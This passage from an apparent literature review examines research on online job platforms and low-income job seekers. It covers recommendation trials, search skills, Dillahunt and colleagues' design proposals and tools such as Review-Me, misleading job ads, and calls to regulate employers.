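Crépon and colleagues grouped people by their beliefs, so the trial doesn't show whether poorer job seekers gained more. But it shows that recommendations can lead to more applications without more people getting jobs. A platform that judges its recommendations by clicks or applications could therefore overestimate how much they help.

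Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that the kind of recommendation matters. *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* (Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari, 2025) compared skill-based and experience-based recommendations in a trial with more than 1,250 participants. Both tended to improve job finding. Skill-based recommendations worked particularly well for people with limited experience or a previous job that had suited them badly, whose work history offers little basis for recommendations. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) tested employer recommendations in France. Applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as effective as applications to the average firm, but people sent only modestly more of them, so the rate of finding short-term jobs rose by just 1%.

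All of these trials tested suggestions made to job seekers. None tested software that ranks applicants for employers, where a low score can mean that no one reads the application. Their results also don't show how American job seekers of different races or incomes fare on commercial sites such as Indeed.

### The role of search skills

How well people use a platform may matter more than how often they use it. De Marco, Dumont and Helsper (2026), in *The reproduction of structural inequalities in online job search strategies and outcomes*, analyzed a representative survey of 1,103 Spanish job seekers. People with better online job-search skills were more likely to get an interview through an employment platform. These skills mattered more than basic digital skills and were unevenly distributed.

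*Jobless and burnt out* (De Marco, Dumont and colleagues, 2023), an earlier article by some of the same researchers, suggests how the skills help. It found that highly skilled people were more likely to get a job online because they could build a coherent profile and make their applications visible. Both could also affect how software ranks a candidate, though neither article tested that.

The Spanish survey is better suited than the American one to studying how platforms help people. Its sample was representative, and its outcome was an interview obtained through a platform, whereas the callbacks in the American survey could have come from any application. It also measured skill at searching online, which Dillahunt and colleagues did not. If better-off Americans are better at searching online, that skill could explain part of the link between income and callbacks. It probably wouldn't explain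 all of it, because de Marco and colleagues still found inequalities in who got interviews after allowing for search skills and other digital resources.

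## What do the authors want platforms to change, and would it work?

Dillahunt and colleagues address most of their recommendations to the companies and designers behind job sites. They want sites to include low-wage workers, encourage people to search more broadly and with clearer goals, and offer more help with advice, referrals and training. Almost all of these proposals would change what job seekers see or do, and few would require employers to do anything.

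### Marketing to low-wage workers

Dillahunt and her coauthors aim their marketing advice mainly at LinkedIn, because they think its professional image puts lower-income people off. They suggest that companies change their marketing and design to include blue-collar workers, or build tools specifically for low-wage workers and their employers. They cite a 2015 article about LinkedIn cofounder Allen Blue, who already hoped to sign up blue-collar workers after the site shed its "elitist image." Five years later the income gap in LinkedIn use was still wide, though the researchers don't say what LinkedIn had tried.

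A bigger problem is that employers filling low-wage jobs may not use LinkedIn either. For *Uncovering the Promises and Challenges of Social Media Use*, Lu and Dillahunt (2021) interviewed 15 people in southeast Michigan who recruited for jobs paying less than $14.50 an hour. None of them used LinkedIn for those jobs, and one regional manager guessed that most of her applicants wouldn't know what it was. Thirteen already recruited through social media, and all of them used Facebook most. Persuading warehouse workers to join LinkedIn would do little for them unless warehouses also advertised there.

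A profile might still help someone who applies elsewhere. Four of the recruiters said a profile reflected well on a low-wage applicant, partly because it showed extra effort. But that advantage depends on profiles being unusual, so it would shrink if a marketing campaign made them more common.

### Prompting people to search differently

People who scored higher on exploratory or focused search were more likely to get callbacks, so Dillahunt and colleagues want sites to encourage both. To encourage exploration, a site like Indeed could point users to employers' own pages, question-and-answer sites, LinkedIn or O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations, and recommend jobs 10 miles away instead of 5. For focused search, the researchers mention tools that ask people to name a dream job and then show them a path to it.

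These prompts could help poorer job seekers the least, because both strategies were more weakly linked to callbacks at lower incomes. The researchers point this out but still recommend the strategies for job seekers in general. If the strategies cause callbacks, a prompt that changed everyone's behavior equally would widen the gap in callbacks between richer and poorer job seekers.

The Swedish trial gives some reason for optimism, because its recommendations helped less-educated and unemployed people more than others. But those recommendations were for specific vacancies, which are more useful than a reminder to stay open to new opportunities.

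Doubling the search radius quadruples the area it covers, but all the added jobs are more than 5 miles away, and someone without a car may not be able to reach them. A recruiter in Lu and Dillahunt's study had seen people on Facebook ask for jobs on a bus line for this reason. A filter for travel time by public transport would suit these job seekers better than a larger radius.

People who search broadly can also end up applying for everything. Seven of the 15 recruiters complained about getting too many applications from Facebook, where applying took one click, and some concluded that the applicants weren't serious. If everyone sends more applications, employers have more to read and each application may count for less.

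### Question-and-answer sites and skills

The case for adapting question-and-answer sites to low-wage work is weak, because the survey offers no direct evidence that using these sites leads to callbacks. Dillahunt and colleagues cite a study as evidence that sites like Stack Overflow help professional programmers, but judging by its title, the study was about a networking site for graphic designers. They recommend interviewing people who use question-and-answer sites to find out what they do there, which should happen before any redesign.

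Kingsley, Silberman and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 27 low-income job seekers for *Your Duties Are To Sweep A Floor Remotely*, and reported that people could use Glassdoor reviews to check an employer's claims about its workplace. Some interviewees had moved from the large job sites to smaller ones for their occupation, or to WhatsApp groups for local workers in their trade. Several got better results from small platforms and thought this might be because people there reviewed the ads. A question-and-answer site for low-wage work might do best if it were also local and specific to an occupation.

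Dillahunt and her coauthors also want sites to recommend jobs by skill instead of job title. For example, someone with strong communication skills might see openings for event organizers and human resource specialists. The trial by Bächli and colleagues gives this proposal more direct experimental support than any of the others. But matching only on a skill as general as communication could return a huge number of jobs, and it would ignore the other qualifications an employer may want.

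### Advice, referrals and social support

Dillahunt and colleagues think platforms could do more to help with advice, referrals and training, since respondents used them less for these purposes. But low use could also mean that people prefer to get this help elsewhere.

The evidence on online training is discouraging. In a January 2021 policy brief, Dillahunt and colleagues described interviews with 22 people who had taken massive open online courses, which are free or cheap. None said the courses had helped them move to a new job, although many who already had work found the courses useful. In a separate analysis of more than 42,000 students, only 9% said they couldn't afford a formal education. A job site that simply added such courses might mostly help people already doing well.

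The proposal to support social contact draws on the survey's questions about perceived social support. Respondents felt slightly less supported the more often they used non-career social media. Ten more uses a month were associated with a score 0.12 points lower on the four-point scale, about the same difference as was associated with $30,000 less in income. Using Indeed had a weak positive association with perceived support that was not significant at the 5% level, and the other platforms had no significant association.

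The negative association for social media is strongest at higher incomes, and the model's estimate is close to zero for someone whose income is $30,000 below the average. For LinkedIn, the association becomes more positive as income rises. Both interactions with income are small, the one for LinkedIn is barely significant, and the model explains only about 8% of the variation in support.

Dillahunt and colleagues suggest that social media could help lower-income people build connections, especially those who have few connections offline. They write that these job seekers' use of non-career sites "was more associated with perceived social support," but this is true only in comparison with the negative association among higher-income job seekers. They also acknowledge that causation could run either way. Using social media might take time away from friends and family, or people with plenty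 of support might have less reason to look for help on Facebook.

They suspect that the support scale is outdated because it is older than smartphones and social media, but its content may be a bigger problem. One Detroit woman quoted in the policy brief had a brother who interviewed applicants at his workplace, so he could tell her what to say and how to improve her resume. Her answers to the scale's questions about rides and family problems could be the same if he had been out of work for years.

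The policy brief has two more specific ideas for platforms. One is to let users link their social media accounts so the site can show them contacts who might help. This would most help people who already know someone useful. The other is to show job seekers anonymized applications from people who got interviews, which would give those without such contacts some of the same inside knowledge.

### The group's own tools

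Dillahunt's research group has built some of the tools it recommends. In *Designing Future Employment Applications for Underserved Job Seekers* (2018), Dillahunt, Lam and colleagues came up with ten ideas and tested them by "speed dating," which meant showing people a series of storyboards and asking which products they would want. Eleven Detroit job seekers, most of them African American, ranked their top three. Review-Me, a tool for getting feedback on resumes, was the most popular, followed by SkillsIdentifier and DreamGigs.

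Review-Me sends a resume to volunteers, who rate it from one to five stars and write comments. In the first trial, with 17 job seekers and 15 volunteers, the main difficulty was getting resumes into the system. Most participants had no digital copy at first, or had kept their only one on a USB drive that was lost or stolen. The researchers changed the tool to accept photos of resumes, then tested it for a month with 23 people.

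*New Directions in Employment and Training Research and Evaluation* (Putnam, Dillahunt and Glosser, 2021), a brief for the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, reported that these participants became more confident in their ability to search for work. Dillahunt (2020) was more cautious in *Positive Feedback and Self-reflection*, which described the original study, an eight-month randomized field experiment with Review-Me and a second tool, Interview4. The interviews suggested that participants gained confidence, felt better about job searching and had a stronger sense that others approved of it, but the survey results were mixed.

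SkillsIdentifier asks for a person's previous jobs and the job they want. For each previous job, it lists three skills that the desired job also requires and adds them to a resume template. A construction worker applying for a customer service job, for example, might learn to emphasize teamwork and problem solving. Dillahunt and Hsiao (2021) tested the tool with 20 job seekers, who said it made them more aware of their transferable skills. But the job seekers disliked having to enter job titles exactly as O*NET words them, and they found skills such as "active listening" too vague.

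DreamGigs lists what someone would need for their ideal job and suggests paid or volunteer work that would help them work toward it. Five social workers and 15 job seekers helped improve it over three rounds of design. The first version listed only skills, so the researchers added the knowledge and abilities each job requires. They took listings from Indeed and VolunteerMatch, which participants trusted more than Craigslist because they knew Craigslist had scams.

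None of these tests showed that a tool helped people find work. In a December 2021 brief, Putnam and colleagues wrote that no one had run large, rigorous tests of such tools or of the design approach behind them, and they recommended randomized trials. Dillahunt co-wrote the brief, so this is partly her own assessment of the evidence.

Later work by the group doesn't seem to have filled the gap. *I Know I Can Do the Job* (Hui, Filipof and colleagues, 2026) describes a design workshop in a public housing community, where an activity helped people reflect on and describe their strengths. This could lead to better employment profiles, but the design is still at an early stage.

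Researchers could test Review-Me without following people until they found jobs, by applying with resumes from before and after volunteers improved them and comparing the callbacks. The January 2021 policy brief describes an audit study that used this method on Indeed to compare other resumes, and found no evidence that driving for a ridesharing service brought more callbacks than a gap in employment.

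### Misleading job ads

A better resume doesn't help when the advertised job doesn't exist. Kingsley and colleagues concluded from interviews with 27 people that poor job ads are a major barrier for low-income job seekers. Each interviewee had earned $45,000 or less in the past year and had looked for work in the past two years.

Many ads left out the pay, hours or location, or gave misleading information. An ad might offer "up to $20 per hour" for a job that paid $10. One woman found that jobs listed as remote could require training at an office several states away. Some ads for desk jobs required applicants to be able to lift 50 pounds, which put off at least two disabled interviewees. Another interviewee followed a series of Instagram accounts as part of what looked like a job application and never heard back.

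The job seekers learned to recognize the warning signs of fake job ads, but ads for real low-wage jobs often had the same signs. So they passed over some real jobs and applied for some fake ones. Some stopped tailoring their applications and sent them out in bulk. A few got job offers this way, but the jobs often paid less than their previous ones or suited them badly.

Kingsley and her coauthors argue that "job-seekers are not, largely, the problem." They say employers and platforms have to change, and governments should make them if necessary. Their interviewees wanted platforms to verify who was posting each ad and to consider requiring every ad to include pay information.

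Kingsley and her coauthors say this answers a question that the 2020 survey left open, but they broadened the question. Dillahunt and colleagues asked what might stop low-income people from using question-and-answer sites for exploratory searches. Kingsley and colleagues quoted this as a question about digital platforms in general, then extended it from exploratory searches to successful use of any kind. Their interviews don't explain why lower-income people use question-and-answer sites less.

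The researchers also cannot show that bad ads contribute to the income gap in callbacks, because the study had no higher-income group for comparison. They did not try to measure how common bad ads are. But there is little doubt that the problem is real. Detroit job seekers in the group's earlier research also complained about scams and unreliable listings.

Misleading or incomplete job ads would undermine several of the survey's recommendations. Searching more broadly means reading more ads, which wastes more time if many are misleading. A focused search is difficult when ads leave out the pay and hours. Matching by skill will fail if an employer copied the job description from another position. Fixing the ads first would make the other changes more likely to work.

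### Changing what employers do

Lu and Dillahunt also concluded that better technology would not be enough. Social media let job seekers contact recruiters directly, but recruiters still decided whom to answer and could end a conversation without explanation. One recruiter considered it a red flag if someone asked whether they would have to pass a drug test, and an applicant who did so might never learn that this was why the recruiter stopped replying.

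Some of the problems had technical solutions. Facebook automatically generated resumes from people's personal profiles. These resumes often had little or no work history, which some recruiters took as a lack of interest. Lu and Dillahunt suggest that the site could explain what information to provide and let people keep a separate profile for job searching. To reduce the imbalance of power, however, they want the law to require employers to tell applicants whether anyone has reviewed their application, why contact on social media ended and how many positions are available.

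Fifteen interviews in one region can't show how widespread these practices are, and recruiters may have described their behavior too favorably. But job seekers want much the same thing. Kingsley and colleagues' interviewees asked employers to reply to every applicant and take down ads for filled jobs. They also suggested that platforms display how often each employer responds. Telling applicants that a job has been filled would take very little effort. Giving every applicant a reason would take much more, and employers with hundreds of applications might respond with a standard phrase.

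Both groups of researchers support regulation and better design, which are compatible. Putnam and colleagues list poor transportation, weak enforcement of antidiscrimination law and limited internet access as problems that digital tools probably can't solve. For *Implications for Supporting Marginalized Job Seekers* (2021), Dillahunt, Garvin and colleagues interviewed 21 employment center staff, including ten who worked with employers to make jobs more inclusive. The Social Innovations Group (2024), which Dillahunt leads, calls for more inclusive marketing and for rules on transparency in hiring. Kingsley and colleagues want research on tools and training for job seekers to continue.

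Rules about job ads would also need enforcement. One of Kingsley's interviewees described how an employer responded to a Colorado law requiring ads to include the salary. It offered the job only to people living outside the state, left out the salary, and required the new hire to move to Colorado.
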